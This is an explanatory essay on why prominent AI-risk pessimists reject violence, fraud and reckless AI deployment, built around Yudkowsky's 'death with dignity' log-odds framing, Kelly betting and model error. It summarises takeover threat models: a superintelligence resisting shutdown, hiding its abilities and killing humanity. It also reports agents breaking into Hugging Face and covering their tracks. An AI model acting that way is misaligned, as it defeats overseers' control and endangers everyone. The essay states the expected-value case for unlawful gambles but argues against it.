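# Why some AI-risk pessimists reject desperate gambles

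## What a doom estimate is, and the case for desperate gambles

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) for a living expect it to kill everyone. They are thinking of what happens if the companies now racing towards human-level systems go on to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. A pessimist here is someone who thinks it likely, or nearly certain, that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity unless its development stops or changes. Several of the best-known pessimists reject violence, fraud and reckless technical shortcuts, and they have given reasons. People new to this view often wonder why anyone who holds it would stop at writing books and lobbying governments, since hardly any act seems too drastic to try if nearly everyone is going to die.

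Eliezer Yudkowsky has been making the pessimists' case for about two decades. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. It spent years on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, and now mostly argues for governments to halt the race. In April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, left Google to join it in 2014. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. He and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a London company that set out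 to work on alignment, and campaigns for strict limits on AI development. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, a leading AI company, before he founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems and shows it to the public.

### Why superintelligence might kill everyone

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) states the reasoning most plainly. It begins by arguing that AI progress need not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In the board game Go, AI systems went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. An AI that can do AI research could also speed up its own improvement.

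MIRI next claims that such a system would pursue goals, though not that it would have feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish needs neither to answer whatever its opponent does with another move towards winning. An AI that could complete a long project despite many surprises would need the same persistence. For almost any goal, an attempt to switch the system off or change its goal is an obstacle like any other.

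Developers, meanwhile, cannot reliably choose a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts a very large network until its outputs score well, without anyone writing in its goals, and engineers cannot tell from the result what those goals are. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste served them well until they invented junk food. MIRI also thinks testing doesn't solve the problem, because the behavior of an AI with no chance of seizing power is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one, so developers would have to get the goals right the first time an AI had that chance.

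A superintelligence with the wrong goals would then kill people without malice, because it would have other uses for the energy and matter they live on and a reason to remove a species that could build a rival. To argue that it could, MIRI asks the reader to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, and so get through about two centuries of work every week.

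Critics dispute every one of these steps, and modest disagreements compound. One reviewer of the Yudkowsky and Soares book split the route to disaster into five stages: a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe enough, 30% that better alignment methods also fail, 40% that people do not shut the AI down after an alarming near miss, and 80% that it can then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. If the reviewer had put each stage at 90%, it would have been 59%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain at every stage, so the gap between 2.6% and near-certainty comes from several disagreements. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find an alignment method that works, and it expects no useful near miss, because a superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could win outright.

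In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and often tried to cover their tracks. Soares found some hope in the break-in, since it let the public see part of his argument borne out without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. It also suggests that weaker systems will misbehave visibly before much stronger ones arrive, as the reviewer expected. But AI companies kept building AI systems. The reviewer had something worse in mind than a break-in, so the companies' response is weak evidence about how people would respond to an AI that had openly tried to seize power.

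### What the numbers measure

A doom estimate, or p(doom), is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. There are also no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just making a wild guess". He still gives his own, usually 10% to 20%, although MIRI quotes him in April 2024 putting the risk above 50%.

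Estimates of doom vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Torres, who is sceptical of the pessimists' case, sets that figure beside Yudkowsky's, which is above 95%, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter that the chance was 99.5%, according to the profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

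People outside MIRI's circle now give high figures too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The next month Soares said he thought it more than 50% likely that humanity does not have a decade left. In November Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who now sits on its board, told an audience that building AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover, according to Wilkins' *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (2026). On a podcast that month, summarised in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*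 (2026), he put the risk for the coming year nearer 10% than 1%.

Less prominent people have also changed their estimates. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) describes raising an estimate of 3.38% to 17.42% in little more than a year. The decimals are best taken as a joke about precision. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show on AI doom, explains in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* how he gets on with ordinary life while holding that estimate.

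Comparing these numbers directly would be a mistake, because they are estimates of different things. Hubinger was talking about extinction in ten years. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gave "maybe 20%" for a single year, but the passage quoted in Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, shows that he was including wars and bioweapon releases that only stop people going about their lives. Some of the largest figures are conditional. Christiano's even odds apply if developers build as fast as they can. MIRI's research leadership puts extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, which MIRI hoped to encourage by publishing the estimate.

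The condition matters because someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely if governments do nothing puts humanity's chance of survival at 10% plus whatever governments might add. Soares is pessimistic, but he says of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable." Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand electronic copies and asking for all hands on deck in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which suggests they still think persuasion could help.

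### Three kinds of desperate gamble

A desperate gamble is an unethical, unlawful or reckless act whose defenders say nearly everyone will die without it. Such proposals come in three kinds.

In one kind of desperate gamble, a group that believes its rivals will build a lethal AI deploys its own before properly checking it, hoping to use it to stop them. The most ambitious version is a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from ever building a dangerous AI. Another kind is unlawful violence or sabotage against AI companies, their staff or their equipment. The last kind is deceit or fraud for the cause, such as faking or exaggerating evidence of danger, or swindling people to pay for safety research.

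Not all pessimists reject force when governments use it openly. Soares told his interviewer that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if Canada had a real chance of building a superintelligence, and compared this with American strikes on Iranian uranium plants. Some may find that alarming, but it is a claim about how states should treat a weapons programme, and it does not give private individuals permission to act on their own estimates.

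### The argument for gambling

Wilkins, writing about Christiano, asked why researchers who believe such things are not "ripping the wires out of the walls". The jibe has a serious argument behind it, and a small example shows its force.

Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, with every lawful effort already counted, and some terrible act would raise it to 3%. The act would almost certainly fail to save anyone. But two percentage points of about 8 billion people is 160 million lives in expectation, meaning the average number saved if the same gamble could be repeated many times, and few crimes in history have killed that many people. This figure counts only people alive today, and including future generations would make it far larger. Torres, who thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it brings, cites writers who also count the people who would never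 be born, and who estimate that the galaxy could hold 10^45 of them per century.

If everyone will very probably die soon, the act also does less harm, because most of the broken laws, ruined lives and even deaths it causes fall on a world that was about to end anyway. Recklessness has less of a downside too, since a blunder can lower the chance of survival by ninety percentage points when that chance is 90%, but by only one point when it is 1%. A hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute is right to take off its goalkeeper for the same reason. On this reasoning the gamble is more than permissible, and someone who refuses it seems to be putting their own clean hands ahead of 160 million lives.

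The argument is valid as far as it goes, but it needs four things to be true together:

1. The estimate is right. Survival really does stand near 1%, and the person doing the sum has not made a mistake somewhere in the reasoning behind it.
2. The act really raises the odds. A gain from 1% to 3% is easy to write down, and someone has to have grounds for the 3%.
3. It costs no better chance. If a lawful campaign for a halt treaty (an international agreement, enforced by states, to stop AI development short of superintelligence) could have brought survival to 4%, and the act wrecks the campaign, then the gambler has thrown away a point.
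4. No moral rule forbids it. The sum shows that the act has good expected results, which settles what one may do only if results are all that counts.

Every reason that pessimists give for restraint denies at least one of these premises. Those who distrust their own estimates deny the first, and a critic who puts doom at 2.6% denies it outright. Those who say that unlawful force would not stop AI development deny the second. The damage a gamble does to other people's safety work counts against the third, and also against the second if the damage is large enough. Anyone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever the stakes can accept the first three premises and still refuse to gamble. Yudkowsky's dignity proposal, which measures survival in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure), bears mainly on the second and third, because it gives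 weight to the slow, ordinary work that a gamble can ruin. Doubts about the estimate are less useful to someone who puts doom at 99.5% than to Ord, who puts it at one in ten, so that person's refusal has to rest more on the other three premises.

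## Maximising the log-odds of survival

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. He began by claiming that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. People who believe this struggle to keep working because nothing they do seems to change the outcome, so Yudkowsky proposed that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

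Yudkowsky gave the example of Chris Olah's research into the inner workings of neural networks. He expected this research, at its pace in 2022, to let someone at an AI company give a highly speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the project would go ahead with rivals close behind. Even if the leading companies held back, he thought another would destroy the world about a year later. He still thought it better for humanity to die after such a warning than without anyone having looked, and better that MIRI had tried to solve alignment and failed than that nobody had tried.

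Yudkowsky defines dignity as a gain in the log-odds of survival, so the only way to earn it is to make survival more likely. The first questioner he imagines asks whether dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky answers. "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?"

### Which parts were a joke

Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, many readers were unsure how much of it Yudkowsky meant. A colleague at MIRI replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed, that the post contained two jokes. One was the title, because neither a high doom estimate nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. The other was the last answer, where Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" to a questioner who asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke. The colleague called the rest an honest statement of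 Yudkowsky's views, no more exaggerated than his writing usually is. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), came to much the same conclusion, having heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days. The phrase also comes up often in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021.

The colleague then clarified that, despite what the title might suggest, MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and would not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Not everyone there put the chance of success below 5%, either. Five MIRI researchers had answered the colleague's survey a year earlier, estimating the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people may be a skewed sample, but three of them were far from certain of failure. A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, did think success very unlikely. This view was not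 new, since the Financial Times had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

One reader complained that if Yudkowsky really was so pessimistic, the "Why, of course!" was a lie, in a post that told people not to lie. Yudkowsky replied that lies are meant to deceive, and that a false statement everyone knows to be false deceives nobody. But not everyone knew this one was false. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech that quotes the post at length, admits to having stared at the post for a while without knowing how seriously to take it.

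### Counting in bits

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If humanity's chance of survival is *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). A 50% chance gives odds of 1 to 1, a 90% chance gives 9 to 1, and a 0.1% chance gives 1 to 999. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds in bits = log₂ ( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

In base 2, adding one bit to the log-odds doubles the odds. Yudkowsky measures dignity in these bits, so a project that doubles humanity's odds of survival earns one bit of dignity, whatever the odds were before.

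| Chance of survival | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

One bit raises the chance of survival by about 167 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 0.1%. Yudkowsky described doubling a very small chance of survival as a move "from 0% to 0%", and thought this was why people lose heart. The zeros come from rounding, and going from 0.1% to 0.2% saves 8 million people in expectation, counting only those now alive. The MIRI colleague said that the 0% was not literal, and that a figure as low as one in a billion would have come as a great shock.

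Speyer points out that it matters how small the chance of survival really is. In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably bad if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the tiny chance that it isn't, multiplied by the enormous harm, seems to make paying rational. If humanity's chances were so low that one needed logarithms to keep track of them, working for survival because the future might be wonderful would be the same sort of reasoning. Speyer doubts that the chances are that low, and notes that people sensibly wear seatbelts on short journeys when the risk of a serious crash is around one in a hundred million. A 0.1% chance of survival is a hundred thousand times larger than that. Most of the difficulty at 0.1% is therefore emotional, and counting in bits is meant to help with that.

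### The logistic success curve

If effort adds bits at a steady rate, the chance of survival plotted against effort forms an S-shaped curve, called the logistic success curve. It is almost flat near 0%, steep around 50%, and almost flat again near 100%. It becomes a straight line when the vertical axis shows log-odds.

The idea was already in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue between Coral, a security expert, and Amber, who has invested in a trading-drone company whose head does not take security seriously. Amber pleads that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would do a great deal of good. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. The odds against this project are 1,000,000 to 1. A few tactful tips might make success five times as likely, bringing the odds to 200,000 to 1,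 but both chances round to 0.0%. A project with a 15% chance would be on the part of the logistic curve where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

The arithmetic supports Coral's claim. Multiplying the odds by five adds 2.3 bits, which would raise a 15% chance to 47%. To get from a million to one against to Amber's 10%, the project would need nearly 17 bits, or more than seven fivefold improvements.

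Coral concludes that people have to triage, and that Amber should give up on the company. Five years later, Yudkowsky used the same curve but told people to keep going. The advice differs because Amber can look for a better-run drone company to back, but nobody can do the equivalent for humanity.

The steady rate is an assumption, and one reader offered a way to justify it in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose alignment works only if the quality of the research passes some threshold *T*. Quality is uncertain, with an average of *m* and a spread of *s*, and more work raises the average. If the uncertainty has the shape that statisticians call a logistic distribution, the chance of success is

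1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* − *T*)/*s*))

and its log-odds, in natural logarithms, are simply (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Each unit of extra quality then adds the same amount, 1/*s*, whether the threshold is near or far.

If the distribution is normal rather than logistic, raising the average by one standard deviation adds about 4.1 bits when it starts three standard deviations below the threshold, but only 2.3 bits when it starts half a deviation below. Bits would then be easiest to gain where pessimists think humanity is, which is more encouraging for them than the logistic version. Nobody has data on the true shape, though, so the logistic's straight line is best treated as a convenient approximation.

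Christiano, commenting on the same post, disagreed with most of its empirical claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the measure, which he thought let people with very different doom estimates agree about the value of a piece of work. He imagined a great success in alignment research that might cut his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The reduction is ten times larger for Christiano in percentage points, but in log-odds it is about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. Another commenter compared the problem to picking a combination lock in the dark. Two people who learn the first digit can agree that they have gained 3.3 bits, even if one thinks the lock has three dials, the other thinks it has ten, and they still disagree about whether they will ever open it.

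The evidence on whether counting this way keeps people going is a handful of anecdotes. Ladish accepted the goal of maximising log-odds but found the word "dignity" depressing, since a web search for "dying with dignity" turns up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for steering towards the few draws that could still win. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. However, some readers of the post wrote that it had made them decide to work on alignment. One of Ladish's readers defended the word on practical grounds, arguing that when two plans both look like a 0% chance, people may still be able to see which is more dignified, and so pick the better one.

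### What happens to "nothing left to lose"

Measuring survival in log-odds also removes part of the case for desperate gambles, which was that a blunder matters little when hope is nearly gone. A blunder that lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0.1% loses 3.3 bits, the same as one that lowers it from 90% to about 47%. Someone who maximises log-odds therefore has as much reason to protect a 1% chance as an optimist has to protect a 90% one.

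Maximising the log-odds of survival does not rule out every drastic act. An act that raised the chance of survival from 1% to 3%, with no risk of lowering it, would gain 1.6 bits even if it were a crime. Yudkowsky has other reasons for not dropping his ethics, and for distrusting people who assume a scheme will work because they will die otherwise. The log-odds measure counts only against gambles that could lower the chance of survival. In practice that includes most of them, because a failed act of violence or a reckless deployment usually makes things worse.

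### The charge of incoherence

The most technical objection in the comments was that nobody should maximise log-odds at all. The commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a fair coin toss that leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The coin toss gives a better overall chance of survival, 0.55%. But its two outcomes have log-odds of −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, equivalent to a survival chance of only about 0.32%. The flat 0.5% has log-odds of −7.64 bits, so someone who maximises expected log-odds turns down the coin toss and accepts a lower chance of survival.

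The commenter put this in terms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. Here the only final outcomes are survival and extinction, so anyone who satisfies the axioms and prefers survival must rank options by their total chance of survival, however many coin tosses come first. Average log-odds also depend on the tosses. Before the coin lands, the chance of survival is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits in log-odds. Averaging the log-odds that would follow each result of the toss gives −8.30 bits, though the physical situation is the same.

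Someone who wanted to maximise expected log-odds would give something up to avoid learning how the coin had landed, even when knowing would be useful. They might also avoid testing an alignment method, since a clear result in either direction spreads out the odds and lowers the expected score. This would fit poorly with the movement's wish for AI companies to test more.

Averaging log-odds penalises risk when the chances of survival are below 50%, as pessimists believe they are, and rewards it when they are above 50%. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to leave humanity with a 90% or a 99% chance of survival. The average chance is 94.5%, but the average of the log-odds corresponds to 96.8%, so someone maximising log-odds would prefer the gamble to a guaranteed 95% chance. An optimist who adopted Yudkowsky's unit as an actual goal would therefore accept some gambles that lower humanity's overall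 chance of survival.

Yudkowsky's account of his own working life fits the objection better than it fits his log-odds measure. He decided how hard to work by percentage points of survival, although he used bits to advise others how to feel about their work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, where the curve relating log-odds to probability is steep and effort matters most, and that he had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was taking some time partly off. If a bit were equally valuable everywhere, as his definition of dignity implies, he would have had no reason to save his greatest effort for the middle of the curve.

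### The reply from betting

Yudkowsky defended maximising log-odds only as a short-term goal, telling the objector, "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities." He drew an analogy with betting. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even money on a coin that comes up in the gambler's favour 51% of the time. Staking everything every round gives the highest average result, because each round multiplies the average by 1.02, but the gambler has a 49% chance of going bankrupt each time. After ten rounds the average has grown by 22%, while the chance of having any money left is about 0.12%. The average comes from the unlikely case in which the gambler wins all ten rounds.

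The standard remedy is the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of a bankroll to stake when bets repeat. At even money, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so here the gambler stakes 2%. This maximises the average logarithm of the bankroll, and over a long enough run it almost certainly beats any strategy that regularly stakes a different share. Yudkowsky claims that pessimists should treat humanity's odds as a gambler treats a bankroll, looking for projects that multiply the odds by a modest factor and refusing those that might wipe out the odds entirely.

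He attached three conditions. There must be later opportunities to multiply the odds in the same way. No later opportunity can add a fixed amount of probability regardless of what came before. And the series of opportunities must be able to continue until further gains are worth less, which for survival happens as its probability approaches 100%.

These conditions matter because the Kelly criterion is contested even for money. *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that the best reasons for following it depend on valuing money logarithmically, so that doubling one's wealth is equally good for the rich and the poor. *Weird Things About Money* adds that someone who values money this way breaks none of the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, because they are maximising the expected logarithm of their money. The same defence doesn't work for survival. A person can care less about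 the second million than the first, but humanity either survives or it doesn't, and a 2% chance of survival is not itself an outcome. Someone might care about the manner of humanity's death for its own sake, and prefer that humanity had tried to survive. That would be coherent, but it is a different goal from survival and gives no reason to count survival in log-odds.

The objector had a stronger reply about the first condition. A probability of survival already accounts for expected future gains, whereas a gambler's bankroll does not include future winnings. If pessimists expected to gain ten more bits over the coming years, their estimate today should already be higher. So anyone who puts survival at 0.1% does not expect to gain many bits, which seems to remove the reason for using the Kelly strategy. The objector still accepted that log-odds could be a useful intermediate goal. Programmers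 train a game-playing AI by rewarding it for each level cleared, even when they only care whether it finishes the game, and Yudkowsky agreed that dignity was a proxy of that kind.

### One bet left

Maximising the expected log-odds of survival can mean rejecting a gamble that would raise the overall chance of survival. For example, if humanity's chance of survival is 0.3%, this rule would reject an act with a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 5% and a nine-in-ten chance of cutting it to 0.01%.

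The gamble gives an average survival chance of 0.51%, compared with 0.3% for doing nothing, and the difference is worth about 17 million lives in expectation. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of about 0.02%, which is four bits worse than doing nothing. The log-odds result also depends heavily on how bad failure is. If failure left a 0.001% chance of survival instead of 0.01%, the average chance would fall only from 0.51% to 0.50%, but the chance corresponding to the average log-odds would fall about eightfold, to roughly 0.002%. Nobody can estimate the difference between those two kinds of failure. For the gamble to be at least as good as doing nothing in log-odds, failure would have to leave at least a 0.22% chance, a loss of no more than about a quarter of humanity's present chance.

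If this is the last decision that affects survival, the betting analogy gives no reason to refuse. The preserved 0.3% cannot grow in a later round, so the right comparison is 0.51% against 0.3%. *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* makes the same objection about money, arguing that the Kelly rule ought to turn gradually into ordinary maximisation as the number of rounds falls to one, but that logarithmic utility never does. Yudkowsky's own long-term rule also favours taking the gamble. A pessimist who still refuses needs another reason, such as a moral rule.

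However, people seldom know that a bet is the last one, and the possibility of later help can change which option is better. Suppose that after the decision some further help, such as an effective treaty or a scientific advance, adds ten bits to humanity's log-odds of survival. If humanity declined the gamble, its chance of survival rises from 0.3% to 75%. If it gambled, its chance rises from 5% to 98% if it was lucky and from 0.01% to 9% if it was unlucky, for an average of 18%. With four bits of help the two options are almost level, and with more than that refusing is better. These comparisons use the average probability of survival, not log-odds.

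The pessimist doesn't have to expect the help, either. If there is a small chance of the ten bits and otherwise nothing more happens, refusing is the better choice once that chance is above about 0.36%, or one in 275. At that chance, the pessimist's overall estimate of survival, including the possible help, is about 0.6%, compared with the 0.5% implied by Yudkowsky's 99.5% chance of doom. The Kelly strategy can therefore make sense even though, as the objector says, nobody this pessimistic can expect many bits to arrive. It is enough that much of the remaining hope lies in futures where something large and unlikely helps, and where the help does more for a world that is still in decent shape.

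Yudkowsky's second condition matters here. If the later help were a complete solution that gave humanity the same 75% chance whatever anyone had done before, the failed gamble would do no harm in the futures where help arrives, and it would again be right to gamble. But some kinds of help probably depend on how a gamble leaves the world. A treaty needs governments that still trust the people who warned them, and a safety technique needs researchers and a company willing to use it. An alignment method that anyone could apply easily might not depend on what came before.

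The result also depends on how much the gamble could improve the chance of survival. If it offered a one in ten chance of 50% survival instead of 5%, with everything else the same, the average would be about 5%, and refusing would make sense only if the chance of ten bits of later help were above 7.6%. Someone who believed that would put survival at about 6% overall, twelve times what Yudkowsky's figure allows. A pessimist as sure of doom as he is therefore cannot justify refusing such a gamble by appealing to future rounds, and has to deny that any reckless or unlawful act has a one in ten chance of doing so much good.

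## What follows if the doom estimate may be wrong

A reader of Yudkowsky's dignity post asked him about schemes that people had earlier rejected as too risky, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky answered that he preferred long shots that don't explode on failure and "take out the timelines that still had hope in them after all". A timeline here is a possible future. Humanity may already be in less danger than the pessimist thinks, and in that case a failed gamble could ruin a future that would have gone well. This argument doesn't depend on log-odds or on help arriving later.

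Model error is the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is mistaken. Two people can both put the chance of doom at 95% but allow for very different amounts of model error. One might think humanity has a 5% chance of avoiding doom on any reasonable view of AI. The other might be nearly sure that the situation is hopeless, but admit that their theory could be wrong and that humanity's chances would then be quite good. Although the second person is more likely to feel that nothing is left to lose, only they have a whole class of futures with good chances to protect.

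### Where the chance of survival lies

Suppose a pessimist has 90% credence (degree of belief) in a grim model of AI, under which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival. They give the other 10% to a kinder world, where the model is mistaken and the chance is 50%. Their overall estimate of survival is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 0.09% + 5% = 5.09%

About 98% of the pessimists' estimated chance of survival comes from the possibility that their grim model is wrong. Suppose a gamble would raise the chance of survival under that model twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. If the model is wrong, the gamble would do damage, perhaps by discrediting people whose safety work was succeeding, and the chance of survival would fall to 20%.

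| | Grim model (90%) | Kinder world (10%) | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gamble | 0.1% | 50% | 5.09% |
| With the gamble | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |

The gamble looks excellent to anyone who thinks only about the grim model, yet it lowers the overall chance by 1.3 percentage points, which is about 100 million lives in expectation. If *c* is the pessimist's credence in the grim model, the gamble pays only when

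*c* × 1.9 > (1 − *c*) × 30

and that requires *c* to be above about 94%. In other words, the grim model has to be about 16 times as likely as the kinder world, because the gamble can lose about 16 times as much as it can gain.

These calculations use ordinary probability. Someone who instead averaged log-odds over the two worlds would accept the gamble, because it gains 4.3 bits in the grim world and loses only 2 bits in the kinder one.

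One reader who disagrees with Yudkowsky about half the time still endorsed the dignity post, for a similar reason. The reader argued that behaving with dignity gives the best chance if the danger is as bad as Yudkowsky thinks, and kills nobody if the model is wrong about the danger.

The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the gamble cut survival in the kinder world only from 50% to 45%, it would raise the overall chance of survival at any credence in the grim model above about 72%. So the argument is strong against acts with wide side effects and much weaker against acts with few. It is probably strongest against reckless AI deployments. Under the grim model, survival is unlikely because nobody can reliably make a powerful AI safe, so deploying an unchecked one is most likely to fail in the world that was meant to justify it.

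### Comfortable improbabilities

People who propose desperate schemes rarely consider what those schemes would do if the outlook is better than they think. Yudkowsky warned against a habit of thought that leads to this omission, and he called it "conditioning on comfortable improbabilities". Someone with this habit admits that their plan depends on something unlikely, then assumes it anyway because "we're all dead" if it is false.

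The habit has some logic to it. If everyone dies unless some condition holds, no plan can help if the condition fails, so it makes sense to plan for the futures where it holds. A reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea. But the same argument can justify each further assumption. A planner might assume that a particular alignment method will work, then that the leading company will adopt it, then that rivals will stop once they see the result. If each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being true, the plan fits only one future in a thousand.

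Even if the plan guaranteed survival in that one world, it would add at most 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance. A pessimist who starts from 5.09% loses more than that if the plan cuts humanity's chance elsewhere by just a fiftieth. Another reader of the dignity post argued that people should adopt strategies that break moral rules for an even smaller gain, one extra chance in 100,000. If that figure is a probability, a cut of one part in 5,000 to the original 5.09% would cancel the gain. Nobody can predict the consequences of a crime that precisely. Someone replied that most people's estimates of such small gains are wrong, and often have the wrong sign.

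Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about this, though he disagrees with him about much else. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published in June 2022, he advised against deciding that one "might as well assume there's a hope" and then acting as if alignment were unrealistically easy. He wrote that even if alignment does turn out to be easy, it probably won't be easy in the way that person assumed.

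Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, it will be because his model is wrong in some good way he failed to foresee. He calls this a miracle. In the surviving worlds he describes, people kept working on their poor chances until a miracle appeared, and then had "the resources and the sanity" to use it. In one of MIRI's 2021 conversations, he had already argued that people who earn more dignity on the path he expects are better placed if a miracle comes.

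Suppose twenty different pieces of luck could save humanity, and each has a 0.2% chance of happening. Researchers who could make use of any of them have about a 4% chance of getting at least one. If they have staked their money and reputation on their favourite, their chance is 0.2%, and they may have spoiled some of the others.

This advice is vague about what readiness involves. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compared it to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are. That suggests training researchers and learning how current systems work. If powerful AIs turn out to be easy to align, people only have to avoid wrecking things before they find out.

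### Playing to your outs

Ladish took his alternative to dignity from the card game Magic: The Gathering, after a conversation with Eli Rose. A player who is only slightly behind can try to limit the damage, but one who is far behind will almost always lose that way. They therefore play as if they will draw one of their "outs", the cards that could still win the game.

Ladish knew that this sounds like the mistake Yudkowsky described. He wrote that he was not telling people to bet on "some particular unlikely clever scheme", and that most of the work would be looking for outs, such as an alignment strategy that might succeed, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race. He added in the comments that he did not know of any outs, but was working on things they might require.

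Ladish also distinguished unlikely things that people assume because they are comforting from things that must work if anyone is to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to pick one of them and work on it, however unlikely the rest looked. That distinction seems sound, because assuming that a necessary condition for survival will hold does no harm if everyone dies when it fails. People go wrong when they treat their own plan as necessary and forget that humanity might survive some other way.

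Ladish told readers who took his slogan as encouragement to violence that playing to your outs does not license bad plans, and that most crazy or violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work" for the reasons Yudkowsky had given. One commenter objected that when every plan has only a tiny chance of working, following the slogan means choosing the best one, which might be violent even if most violent plans are bad. In a card game, any win beats any loss, so a player who cares only about winning never weighs the harm a move does against how much it improves the odds. Outside the game, an act that added two percentage points to humanity's chance of survival might be worth a great deal of pain, while an act that added a hundredth as much might not be.

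Joe Collman raised a more basic objection in the comments. A Magic player knows what is in the deck and can often count the outs exactly, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. Collman suggested that anyone who adopts the slogan should first imagine someone screaming at them, over and over, "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" A drastic plan to buy time can look rational to someone who assumes that nobody on Earth has found, or will find, an approach they have missed. They can assume this without believing it or noticing, just by forgetting to ask whether it is true.

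Another commenter made the point with a card game. Sometimes one of your outs, the ways you could still win, is that the next few turns will go less badly than you expect. If so, almost any way of playing for a particular card is worse than ordinary good play. The kinder world is an out of this sort, and in the example above it accounts for 98% of the chance of a good outcome.

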